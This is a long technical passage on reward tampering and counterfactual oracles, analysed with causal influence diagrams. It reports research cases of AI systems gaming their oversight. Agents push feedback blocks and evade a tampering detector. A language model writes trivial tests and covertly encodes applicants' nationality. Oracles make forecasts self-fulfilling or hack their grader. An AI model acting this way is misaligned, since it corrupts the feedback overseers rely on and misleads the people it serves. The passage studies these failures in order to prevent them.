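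In the objective diagram, the rewards now depend on the states, and the only directed paths from $\Theta^O_2$ to a reward pass through the agent's own later actions. The agent's only remaining reason to influence its camera is therefore to see better. The environment diagram hasn't changed, since the agent can still cover the camera.

The add-on works only if the agent's beliefs are accurate. Opryshko and colleagues tested it in a garden where an agent waters tomatoes that dry out at random and a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. The agent avoided the bucket only when it judged its plans with a model that tracked the garden's true state. The researchers compare such an agent to a person in virtual reality who still knows where their body is.

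An agent may also be able to change its beliefs by editing the memory that stores them. If its future reward depended on its future beliefs, it could make itself believe that the goal area was full of diamonds. The solution is again to evaluate the future using the agent's current beliefs, and again two kinds of agent do this. The first foresees that it will act badly if its future beliefs are false, so there is a path from its action through its future beliefs and future action to its reward, and it will protect its memory. The second plans as if it will always act on its current beliefs, so it would walk through a magnetic field that wiped its memory if that were the shortest route.

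Everitt and Hutter note that designers can make this choice separately for each component. An agent could be TI-aware about its beliefs and TI-unaware about its reward function, so that it guards its memory but lets its user correct its goals. A pair of diagrams can show this mixture with one deleted link, whereas there is no obvious way to describe it in prose about "goal preservation" or "self-preservation".

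In practice, nobody may be able to read the agent's beliefs. The reward function has to find the belief about diamonds among everything else the agent represents, and the representation may change as the agent learns. The diagram also has separate nodes for the state of the camera and the state of everything else, but there may be no clear boundary between them in the world or in the agent's model of it.

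### Rewards based on the whole history

The last remedy, a *history-based reward*, still uses observations but depends on everything the agent has seen and done so far. If the record shows that the agent stepped on the tile that produces fake diamonds, the function can give no reward for diamonds that appear in the agent's view afterwards. Everitt, Filan and colleagues count this as the main advantage of general utility functions over ordinary rewards, because a function that takes the agent's actions into account can avoid rewarding self-delusion.

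History-based rewards don't remove any causal links, although *Causal Machine Learning* describes the published fixes for reward tampering as doing so. The path $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$ remains, and the reward node gains arrows from earlier observations and actions. Whether tampering increases the reward depends entirely on the reward function. A function that counts every diamond in view rewards the agent for taping up pictures of diamonds, and one that checks the record doesn't, but both have the same graph.

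A suitable function always exists if the agent's beliefs are accurate. Write $H_k$ for the history up to step k, and let the function pay the average value of the state given that history:

$$\hat R(h)=\mathbb{E}[R(S_k)\mid H_k=h]$$

If a history leaves an even chance that a diamond is fake, for example, the function gives half a point for it. By the law of total expectation, $\mathbb{E}[\hat R(H_k)]=\mathbb{E}[R(S_k)]$ under every policy. An agent with this history-based reward therefore ranks all its plans the same way as an agent with belief-based rewards, and neither gains anything by covering the camera. Yet only one of their diagrams contains the tampering path.

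Knowing that the function exists doesn't help much with writing it. Its author would have to work out what each possible history implies about the world, including every way the agent might make the sensors give false readings. If the author didn't know about the tile that adds fake diamonds, the function would reward them as much as real ones.

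## Reward tampering fixes that put the reward function beyond the agent's influence

A current-RF agent makes poor use of its user's corrections. A TI-aware agent may avoid them, and a TI-unaware agent plans as though they will never come. Yet a correction is often the best evidence of what the user wants. The alternative is to score the agent with a reward function that its actions can't change, so that a correction only gives it information about that function. Everitt and Hutter describe two ways to do this, direct learning and the counterfactual reward function.

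### Learning the intended reward function directly

A *direct learning* agent maximises the intended reward function, $\Theta_*$, which it never sees. It does see user data $D_t$, such as instructions, demonstrations or corrections. The main arrows are:

| Arrow | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| $\Theta_* \to R_t$ | the intended function scores each state |
| $\Theta_* \to D_t$ | the data reflect what the user wants |
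| $A_{t-1} \to D_t$ | the agent can influence the data |
| $D_t \to A_t$ | information link |

No arrow leads into $\Theta_*$, so the agent can't tamper with it. The agent can still influence the data, but every directed path from the data to a reward passes through the agent's later actions. Data can therefore raise the reward only by helping the agent choose those actions. Everitt and Hutter conclude that the agent's only possible reason to influence the data is to make them more informative about $\Theta_*$. This conclusion requires versions of the three assumptions behind current-RF optimization: the data affect the world only through the agent, carry no other information about how the world works, and aren't themselves an input to the reward.

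In the grid where a user is ready to correct a reward function that wrongly rewards rocks, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as it can and then gathers diamonds. It would ignore a source it knew to be unreliable.

Programmers who intend to build a direct learner can easily build a TI-unaware agent instead. Everitt and Hutter point out that this happens when the program makes a best guess at $\Theta_*$ from the data so far and scores every future with that guess. Suppose the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, and a delivery is worth 1 if it is the right kind and −1 if it is the wrong kind. Under the present guess, every delivery is worth 0, even one made after asking the user, so asking adds no value. A direct learner scores each future with what it would have learned by the end of that future, so asking a reliable user and then delivering is worth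 1.

### CIRL and reward modelling

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the basis of the off-switch game, is a form of direct learning, but reward modelling isn't. In the 2019 comparison of safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues write the reward-modelling agent's reward as

$$R_t=M(S_t\mid D_1,\dots,D_{t-1}),\qquad D_t=G(S_1,A_1,\dots,S_t,A_t;\Theta_*)$$

where M is the learned reward model and G is whatever turns the agent's behaviour into feedback, usually a person. In CIRL the reward is simply $R(S_t;\Theta_*)$. Matching the human's actions in CIRL with the feedback in reward modelling makes the two diagrams easy to compare:

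| | Reward modelling | CIRL |
|---|---|---|
| What the human supplies | feedback | actions in a shared environment |
| From preferences to reward | only through the feedback | a direct arrow |
| What the human's contribution changes | the reward model | the next state |
| Does the agent see its reward? | yes | no, perhaps not even at the end |

Reward modelling has the path $A_1 \to D_1 \to R_2$, which doesn't pass through any later action of the agent. A flattering progress report that raises the rating for a piece of work from 5 to 8 can increase the agent's later reward if the reward model learns from that rating. A CIRL agent gains nothing from flattery, and may do worse because flattery makes the person's reactions harder to interpret.

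Language models now provide a test of the path through feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of reward modelling, raters compare a model's own answers and a reward model learns from their choices. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a small model to write good answers that mentioned "AI" and poor ones that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the preferred answer mentioned "AI" in 41% of the resulting pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%.

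The reward model learned to reward the keyword itself. Given two answers with similar content, it scored the one with "AI" higher 77% of the time, although GPT-4.1 rated the one without it higher in 79% of such pairs. Further training against the reward model raised the share of answers containing the keyword from 19% to 100%. When Hahm and colleagues instead used reward models to pick the best of several answers, the same method amplified sexist claims, brand promotion and talk of self-preservation.

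The researchers created the link between quality and keyword themselves, so the experiment shows how much influence can travel along the path, but not that a model would exploit it unprompted. The raters correctly preferred better answers, but the reward model inferred the wrong reason for their preference. A direct learner would avoid that error only if it had an accurate model of how people's choices reflect what they want.

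### What the missing path rests on

That account has two parts, and the diagram contains neither. The *prior*, $P(\Theta_*)$, is the probability of each intended reward function before any data arrive. The *likelihood* is the probability of the data given the intended function, the state and the agent's action. Bayes' rule combines them into a belief about what the user wants.

Suppose again that the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds. One agent assumes that users name what they want 90% of the time, and another assumes that they name the opposite 90% of the time. Both expect half of all answers to be "rocks", so no record of answers, however long, favours either assumption. But on hearing "rocks", the first agent is 90% sure that the user wants rocks, and the second is 90% sure that the user wants diamonds. Neither agent can check its assumption, because it sees neither $\Theta_*$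 nor its rewards. Everitt and Hutter therefore say that the likelihood can't be learned from data within the model and that designers have to specify it.

A manipulated user is a more realistic concern than a contrary one. The usual likelihood for CIRL assumes that people act more or less rationally towards their goals. A person whom the agent has misled may not, so an agent with this likelihood can trust a corrupted answer. It can also dismiss a sound correction as noise, like the robot with a bad prior that ignores its off-switch. A TI-unaware agent avoids this second problem because a correction replaces the reward function it uses, whether or not the agent believes the correction is right.

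Everitt and Hutter suggest combining the two, so that the agent learns about $\Theta_*$ but plans as though nobody will ever change its learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace that process with one that always returns the implemented reward function, and the agent has no reason to resist. The result is a TI-unaware current-RF agent.

### The reward function that would have been

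The second design needs no access to the user's true wishes. Designers pick a harmless *safe policy* in advance, such as walking to the user and standing still. The agent then maximises whatever reward function the user would have ended up installing if the agent had followed that policy. Write $\tilde\Theta_t$ for this *counterfactual reward function*:

$$R_t=R(S_t;\tilde\Theta_t)$$

The objective diagram is a twin network. One copy of the variables contains the agent's real actions and their results, and the other contains the safe policy and its hypothetical results. The reward depends on the states in the real copy and the reward function $\tilde\Theta_t$ in the hypothetical copy. The agent's actions have no path to $\tilde\Theta_t$ because they affect only the real copy.

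Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, explain the idea with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that someone will write in the envelope an hour from now can write its own reward function there. If the agent is instead told to maximise the reward function that someone would have written had the agent never been turned on, it can still write in the envelope but gains nothing by doing so.

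Suppose the agent in the grid has learned from exploration how the user corrects reward functions. It predicts that an agent standing next to the user would by now have a function that rewards diamonds, so it gathers diamonds and does not need to collect the correction first.

Both designs leave the agent with an incentive to get information, and the diagram doesn't restrict how the agent gets it. Everitt and Hutter's example is an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. With deliveries worth 1 or −1 as before, suppose a polite question gets the right answer 80% of the time and an interrogation gets it every time. The expected reward is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for asking politely and 1 for interrogating, so asking politely is better for the agent only if the reward function deducts more than 0.4 for interrogation. A good estimate of $\Theta_*$ would presumably include a large deduction, but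 that again depends on the prior.

A counterfactual agent may also ignore corrections that respond to its own behaviour. Suppose it drags rocks through a flower bed and the user adds a penalty for damaging flowers. If the agent had stood still, the flowers would have been fine and the user would not have added the penalty. The counterfactual reward function therefore doesn't include it, and the agent keeps dragging rocks through the flower bed.

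Everitt and Hutter see it as an advantage that this design avoids having to specify a likelihood. Implemented reward functions are visible, so an agent can learn how users change them, as long as the same mechanisms operate in both worlds. But their pseudo-code does not fully avoid the problem. It starts with a prior over $\Theta_*$, uses Bayes' rule to infer $\Theta_*$ from what has happened, which requires a likelihood, and then simulates what a user with those wishes would have done under the safe policy. Before the agent has acted, it could predict this from experience alone, because the prediction only concerns what users do when an agent follows that policy. Once the agent has acted and a user has reacted, the answer can depend on the mechanism behind the reaction, as it did for Ann and Bob.

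### Uninfluenceable and unriggable learning

Armstrong and colleagues give a general test for such designs. They define a *learning process* as a rule that assigns a probability to each reward function R, given the full history h of the agent's actions and observations. The process is *uninfluenceable* if it amounts to finding out a fact about the environment μ:

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

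The history may change the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in, but the environment alone determines the probabilities of the reward functions. Direct learning and counterfactual reward functions both meet this definition.

A process is *unriggable* if, from any point onwards, the expected value of $\bar R_h$ is the same under every policy, where $\bar R_h$ is the average of the reward functions weighted by their probabilities after history h. The agent can then learn, but can't push its learning in a chosen direction on average. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse doesn't hold.

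Their example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, and who adopts whichever career the first parent they ask recommends. Banking is easier, so it pays 10 under the banker's reward function, while medicine pays 1 under the doctor's. Everything turns on what the child believes about the parents:

- If the parents certainly agree, and are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either one reveals the same fact.
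- If each parent's answer is an independent fair coin toss, the process is unriggable. Each offers an even chance of "banker". But it isn't uninfluenceable, because in the world where the mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor", the child's question decides the career.
- If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is *riggable*, and the child picks a career by picking a parent.

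A riggable process can make an agent act against every reward function it might have. For example, if asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whatever the career, the child in the last case still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a grid version, in which each step reduces the reward by 0.1 and an agent that asks nobody stays undecided between the careers. When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent learned to ask nobody and go straight for the banker's money. This was worth ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 under its own undecided reward function, but −0.1 under the doctor's function. The counterfactual agent went directly to the stethoscope and earned 0.9 under the doctor's function. When the parents' answers were independent, the standard agent asked the father because he was nearer, and earned 2.45 on average, compared with 5.0 for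 the counterfactual agent. This second comparison somewhat favors the counterfactual agent, because its safe policy was to go to the mother, whose answer the experimenters took as correct.

An unriggable process can still give an agent bad incentives. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward functions so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins instead. Each reward function has a probability of ½ whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap them, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

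### Is the difference visible in a graph?

In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggested that the two conditions resemble a distinction from statistics. A treatment has *zero individual effect* if it changes nobody's outcome, and *zero average effect* if the changes cancel out. Uninfluenceable learning would correspond to the first and unriggable learning to the second. (Carey's comment has "riggability" for the second, but the sense requires the opposite.)

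We can check this on the parents. Let the treatment be asking the mother instead of the father, and the outcome be 1 if the child becomes a banker and 0 otherwise. An individual is one possible world:

| Mother says | Father says | Effect of asking the mother | Probability if they agree | Probability if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| banker | banker | 0 | ½ | ¼ |
| banker | doctor | +1 | 0 | ¼ |
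| doctor | banker | −1 | 0 | ¼ |
| doctor | doctor | 0 | ½ | ¼ |

When the parents agree, the agent's choice has zero effect on the reward function in every possible world. When they are independent, the effect is +1 or −1 in half of the worlds and averages zero. In the riggable case, only the table's second row is possible, so the average is +1. Carey's suggestion fits these cases if the effect that must be zero is that of the agent's choice. Carey wrote of the effect of the *data*, but the answer the child hears settles the career even when the parents agree.

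All three cases can share one graph, with a path from the child's choice through the answer to the reward function. The first two also share all their observable probabilities, because a child who asks only one parent hears "banker" half the time in both. These two cases differ only in how the hidden variables behind the two answers are related. The process would be guaranteed to be uninfluenceable if the diagram had no such path, but readers can't infer from the path's presence which of the three cases applies.

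Armstrong and colleagues also prove that any unriggable process can be redescribed as an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, and therefore the same optimal behaviour. This makes the missing path look less reassuring. In the example of the independent parents, let $R_B$ and $R_D$ be the two reward functions. Let the world in which both parents say "banker" have the fixed reward function $\tfrac32R_B-\tfrac12R_D$, and let each world in which they disagree have $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$. If the mother says "banker", one world in which the parents agree and one in which they disagree remain possible, and the average of their reward functions is $R_B$, as before.

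The redescribed child can't influence the reward function in any world, so its diagram needs no path from the choice to that function. The theorem also covers the chess agent. We can draw that agent's diagram without the path if we treat the coin that lands after a swap as a different coin from the one that would have landed without it, but the agent still swaps and plays to lose. A proof that an agent can't influence its reward function is therefore useful only to the extent that we can justify calling that function the intended one.

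The post *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* calls processes that are unriggable but influenceable "specific and unstable", and says they generally become riggable if the agent can gain extra information. If the child overheard something that raised the mother's chance of saying "banker" to 60%, asking her would be worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4, against 5.5 for asking the father, and the process would be riggable.

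### Decoupled approval

The designs so far require an agent that reasons about hidden or hypothetical reward functions. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) presents a method that fits ordinary deep learning. It assumes that the agent can corrupt every channel through which it gets feedback, and arranges the training so that corruption doesn't favour the action that caused it.

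The feedback is *approval*, a supervisor's judgement of how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. The agent therefore only has to maximise approval one step at a time. At each step it draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to judge the other, the *query*. Training then makes the query more or less likely according to the approval it received.

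Suppose working deserves an approval of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next approval the agent receives. If the agent gets feedback on the action it just took, it receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. If the feedback is instead about an action chosen independently of the one it took, and the agent tampers half the time, tampering adds an average of 5 to the approval for either action. Working then receives 6 on average and tampering receives 5, which preserves the difference of 1 between the approvals they deserve.

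The general proof is short. Let δ(k) be the true approval of query k and c the corruption, and let $\nabla\log\pi(k)$ be the change to the policy's parameters that makes k more likely. The average update is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta(k)+c)\nabla\log\pi(k)]=\mathbb{E}[\delta(k)\nabla\log\pi(k)]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(k)].$$

The corruption factors out because it depends on the action taken and not on the query. It is then multiplied by $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(k)]$, which is zero because no update can make all actions more likely at once. The remaining update is the one that uncorrupted feedback would have given.

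Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where feedback passed through pairs of blocks, and the distance between the two blocks in a pair encoded a number. The agent could falsify the number by pushing a block. Its task was to gather small apples and then unlock a door to a large one.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| standard, reward through blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
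| the same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| reward that the agent can't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning estimates the value of each action, while policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly. The last row shows that 6% is about what an agent causes by accident. Most of the improvement comes from short-sighted approval, which gives the agent no reason to seek out chances to tamper, and decoupling removes much of the remaining tampering. The agent with the detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time and often escaped detection.

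The test was fairly easy. A network trained on the true rewards supplied the approval, so the supervisor knew the task very well. *REALab* (2020), which introduced the simulated world, acknowledges that its blocks are less relevant to the task than people are to real tasks, which makes tampering less likely.

The proof also assumes that the corruption is the same for every query, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails for a *self-aggrandizing* action, one that raises approval only for itself, as a speech arguing in its own favour might. Suppose tampering adds 10 only to queries about tampering, and the agent tampers with probability p. Queries about tampering then return 10p on average, while queries about working return 1, so training favours tampering once p exceeds 0.1. Below that, training still pushes the agent towards working. This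 fits with what Uesato and colleagues suspect, that the method can tolerate some violations if the agent is unlikely enough to choose such actions at each step.

Uesato and colleagues deliberately analysed learning algorithms instead of objectives, for a reason that applies to causal influence diagrams (CIDs). Their Q-learner needs a correction because it updates some actions more often than others. Without the correction, the agent receives the same kind of feedback but can converge on tampering. In the experiment, its tampering rate was 19% without the correction and 12% with it. A CID of the objective has no node for an update rule, so both versions would have the same diagram.

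### Approval without outcomes

Later work at the same company kept the approval and the short horizon but dropped the separate query. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent to maximise only the reward for its current step, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. They use a CID to prove that the agent has no instrumental control incentive on later states or rewards. An ordinary agent may have such an incentive on all of them, so it may use one step to prepare to cheat in a later one. They note that the recommender scored on predicted clicks is a special case of their method.

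In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made poor code look good. With MONA it earned less reward in training but did better on held-out tests. In another experiment, a model had to summarise loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decide on the loan from the summary alone. Ordinary training taught it to covertly encode the applicant's nationality in the summary, and MONA didn't.

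The cheating returned when Farquhar and colleagues changed the source of the approval. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model and based the approval on how the copy's loan decision turned out, an approach they describe as related to decoupled approval. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen copy picked it up. A diagram would show this failure if it included the new arrow from the next state to the approval, which again completes a path from the agent's action to its reward.

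Without that arrow, the agent may still have an incentive to influence the approval itself, for instance by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. This is the self-aggrandizing action again, and MONA does not protect against it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that cheating within a single step is usually easier to detect, and advise designers to keep each step small enough to evaluate accurately.

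## Counterfactual oracles

Limiting an agent to one step at a time doesn't help if that step can change the facts that determine its score, as a forecast can. In AI safety, an *oracle* is a system that only answers questions, which should make it safer than one that acts in the world. But people act on its answers, so an oracle scored on accuracy can gain by making its answers come true.

### The path from answer to score

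A diagram of the problem needs four nodes: the question, the oracle's answer, the state of the world that settles the question, and the score. An information link runs from the question to the answer. The score has arrows from the answer and the world, because it measures whether they match. If people read the answer before the world settles the question, an arrow also runs from the answer to the world, which completes the path

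$$\text{answer}\to\text{world}\to\text{score}.$$

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues give the example of forecasting a share price one week ahead. Anyone who knows the forecast will take it into account when trading, which may make a good forecast wrong or a bad one right. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* adds that the oracle can gain even if the forecast doesn't come exactly true, because anything that makes the world more predictable raises the oracle's accuracy.

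Ordinary supervised learning has no arrow from the answer to the world. An image classifier learns from labels that people wrote without seeing its answers, so it can't raise its score by changing a label. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues point out that after deployment, such a system keeps acting as if its answers had no effect, even if they do. The arrow appears when designers train the system on live data, such as share prices recorded after traders have seen its predictions.

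### Erasing the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose the *counterfactual oracle* to remove the incentive while keeping the answers useful. They assume the worst about the oracle's abilities: at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it from confinement, and release would bring it the maximum reward. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Someone asks about a quantity F that a machine can measure later, such as a share price in three months.
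2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. A random device decides, with a small probability, to *erase* the answer.
4. If the device spares the answer, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read what it wrote.
5. If the device erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automated system stores it, waits for the value of F, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

Let E be the event of an erasure, and let $I_E$ be 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise. The reward is

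$$R=I_E\,S(F,o),$$

where S is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning a score with the highest expected value when o is the expected value of F. The negative squared error, $-(F-o)^2$, is one such rule. The oracle's best answer is therefore $\mathbb{E}[F\mid E]$, its estimate of F in a world where nobody reads the answer. A message that would trick its readers earns nothing, because the oracle's reward is already fixed at 0 whenever it has readers.

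The automated system must be able to judge the answer without help from its readers, which limits the questions the oracle can be asked. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has an incentive to answer well only if someone tests the treatment even when the answer has been lost.

### A bank that may fail

Suppose someone asks whether a bank will fail this month, and a correct answer earns one point. These invented figures give the probability that each answer turns out to be right:

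| Answer | If people read it | If nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|
| "fail" | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| "survive" | 0.95 | 0.9 |

An ordinary forecaster is scored after publishing its answer, so it chooses "fail", which has an expected score of 0.99, over "survive", which has 0.95. This raises its expected score by 0.04 points but ruins a bank that would probably have survived. The forecaster has an instrumental control incentive on the bank's fate because its expected score would drop from 0.99 to 0.05 if it still answered "fail" but the bank had the fate that "survive" would have brought.

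The counterfactual oracle compares 0.9 with 0.1 and answers "survive". If the erasure probability is 0.01, its expected rewards are 0.009 for "survive" and 0.001 for "fail". Erasing every answer would make both rewards a hundred times larger but wouldn't change their ranking. The other 99% of the time, people read "survive" and the bank's chance of surviving rises from 0.9 to 0.95, but this influence doesn't increase the oracle's reward.

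### Two diagrams

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues draw the oracle as a twin network, with an actual world where people read the answer and a hypothetical world where nobody does. The answer and the hypothetical world have arrows to the score, but the actual world does not. No path runs from the answer through either world to the score, so by the soundness proof the oracle has no instrumental control incentive on the world under any parameterization of the diagram.

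Everitt, Ortega and colleagues instead draw the training procedure, with a separate diagram for each result of the coin toss that decides about erasure. Their two diagrams fit into a table with the earlier cases:

| Situation | Answer → world | World → score |
|---|---|---|
| supervised learning with independent labels | absent | present |
| published forecast, scored afterwards | present | present |
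| oracle whose answer people read | present | absent |
| oracle whose answer the device erased | absent | present |

The oracle can influence the world only when doing so cannot improve its score. We can merge its two diagrams by adding a node for the erasure, with arrows to the world and the score. The merged diagram includes every arrow that operates under either result of the toss, so it contains the whole path from answer to world to score, even though the two arrows never operate together. The graphical criterion therefore allows an incentive that the probabilities and scores rule out, as it does for Taylor's shutdown button with its hidden die.

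The twin network and the merged diagram recommend the same answers only under three conditions:

- The toss is unrelated to anything else that affects F. If staff erased answers only in quiet weeks, the oracle would learn to describe quiet weeks.
- The oracle can't predict the toss. If it knew that people would read its answer, it would expect 0 whatever it wrote and have no reason to write anything useful. An agent with the twin network's objective would still answer well, because its score doesn't depend on the toss.
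- Erasing an answer has no effects of its own. If depositors expected a forecast every Monday and panicked when none appeared, the oracle would learn to predict the panic.

The first two conditions appear in the merged diagram as missing arrows. No arrow leads into the erasure node, and no information link leads from it to the answer. The third condition depends on what the "unread world" means. The erasure procedure settles this by creating such a world, including the panic, while the twin network leaves the modeller to define it.

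Holtman designed a third version, in which erasures happen only in the planning world inside the agent's computer. Nobody has to throw away a real answer, so the environment diagram needs no erasure node. But the oracle gets no feedback from real unread answers, and its accuracy depends on how well it can model a situation that may never occur. The three designs share the objective shown in the twin network but differ in how a system comes to pursue it. The merged diagram shows one way of training for that objective.

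*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) defines that training in familiar machine learning terms. Paul Christiano described the same procedure in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* as a remedy for two common problems, that training data go out of date and that they contain correlations that don't hold in use. He proposes labelling a random subset of live cases, chosen after the system has answered. If the system can't predict the choice, the questions it learns from can't differ systematically from those it answers for users. This guarantee doesn't cover what happens after the system answers, which differs between training and use whenever an answer affects its readers.

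### Is the incentive really gone?

Wei Dai's post originally stated that an oracle can't hack its reward if its output is received only by a secure system that compares it with a label. A later note withdraws this claim. Alex Turner had objected in the comments that the grader is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle, so the oracle's output can affect it. A reply argued that storing the answer in memory and computing a simple distance to the label leaves much less to attack than a human reader does.

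The participants then distinguished two systems. One minimises the true distance between its answer and the label, and the other minimises the grader's output. Training can't distinguish them because they behave identically until they have a chance to hack the grader. Even the first system might break out of its confinement and change the label. The participants concluded that designers need a system that minimises the distance while acting as if it had no influence on the label, which is the twin network's objective stated in words.

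A diagram with separate nodes for the label and the grader would show both threats, as the paths answer → label → score and answer → grader → score. Both threats are cases of reward tampering. But the people in this dispute would draw different diagrams, because they disagree about whether a grader can be secure against a system much more capable than its designers. One commenter on *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* added that nobody could check for such tampering, because the procedure forbids people to look at erased answers. Another participant's milder version of the rule hides the answer only until the episode ends.

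### Later questions and other oracles

The design assumes that an oracle maximises its score on the current question only. Suppose instead that it maximises its total score, and that the bank's failure would make later questions easier, raising its accuracy on each from 0.9 to 1. If it answers "fail" today, it loses 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points if the device erases the answer. But people will probably read the answer, and reading it raises the bank's probability of failure from about 0.05 to 0.98. This adds 0.93 × 0.1 = 0.093 points to each later answer that the device erases. "Fail" is therefore the better answer if at least nine such questions follow. Lowering the erasure probability doesn't help, because it reduces the loss and the gains alike.

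A diagram with several time steps shows this path, which runs from an answer that people read today to the score of an unread answer next month. Scoring each answer separately removes the path from the objective, but training may still select for such influence. In an example from the discussion of Wei Dai's post, an algorithm checks after each episode whether the model reached its goal, and replaces all the model's parameters with random ones if it did not. Each check covers only one episode, but the models that last are those whose actions also help them succeed in later episodes. A diagram of the objective would not show this selection, because it comes from the update rule.

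Other oracles cause a different problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against responding to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle predicts this, its best answer is $\mathbb{E}[F\mid E_1]$, which may describe a world where people have read the second oracle's answer. Its designers want $\mathbb{E}[F\mid E_1,E_2]$, the estimate for a world where people have read neither answer.

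The same thing can happen without anyone breaking the rule. A commenter on Wei Dai's post imagined several groups that each build an oracle and erase its answers independently. Suppose two oracles forecast the bank's fate, and either one's published answer has the effect given in the table. If both answer "fail", then when the device erases one answer, people almost always read the other and the bank fails with probability 0.98, so "fail" is the best answer for each oracle. Both answering "survive" is just as stable, so which answer they settle on depends on how they learned. If one toss erased both answers together, only "survive" would be a best answer.

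A diagram with two oracles would have an arrow from each oracle's answer to the world in which the other's score is determined. But a test for instrumental control incentives would not detect a problem, because neither oracle can raise its own score through the bank. The forecast becomes self-fulfilling again even though neither oracle has an incentive to make it so.

### Few scores, and answers about the wrong world

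Learning from erased answers is slow. At an erasure probability of 0.01, an oracle that needs 1,000 scored answers has to answer about 100,000 questions, and people read about 99,000 of those answers while it is still learning. One commenter on *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* worried that the oracle might produce a dangerous message by chance during this period. The answers that people read get a reward of zero, which can also mislead a learning algorithm into treating them as bad answers. Other participants suggested skipping the update after an answer that people read, and training the oracle beforehand so that erasures only have to keep it up to date. These changes don't alter the diagram. The erasure probability is a parameter that the graph doesn't show, and the best answer doesn't depend on it.

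Even a fully trained counterfactual oracle is accurate only about what happens if nobody reads its prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. Otherwise, the profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would make 6 if nobody saw the prediction, the correct prediction is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for predictions that nobody saw, but not for published ones.

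Such errors can do harm. Suppose the bank in the earlier example would fail with probability 0.6 without a forecast. The oracle then answers "fail", and people who read the answer make failure almost certain. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question *top answer preserving* if publishing answers doesn't change which answer is best. The original bank question doesn't have this property, because the best answer is "survive" if nobody reads it and "fail" if people do.

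Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, considers it a basic flaw that the oracle's answer assumes nobody will read it. Someone who asks a question knows that they will read the answer, so such an answer "describes the wrong world". The objection is weaker for warnings. As Holtman notes, people who ask about future risks want predictions that prove false because someone acted on them. An engineer can use the warning that a dam will burst if nobody reads the answer, but an insurer needs to know whether the dam will burst after the engineer has read it. The twin network shows this difference because the actual and unread worlds are separate nodes and only the unread one leads to the score.

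### Forecasts that stay true once people read them

The alternative is to ask for a forecast that takes its own effect into account. Let f(p) be the probability of an event after someone publishes the forecast p. A forecast stays true if it is a *fixed point*, with f(p) = p. Heitzig traces the idea to economists who proved in 1954 that such forecasts exist under certain conditions. Machine learning researchers now study this as *performative prediction*, a name Perdomo and colleagues gave it in 2020.

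Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that proper scoring rules generally don't lead a forecaster to a fixed point. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts a run on a bank, and

$$f(p)=p-\tfrac32(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

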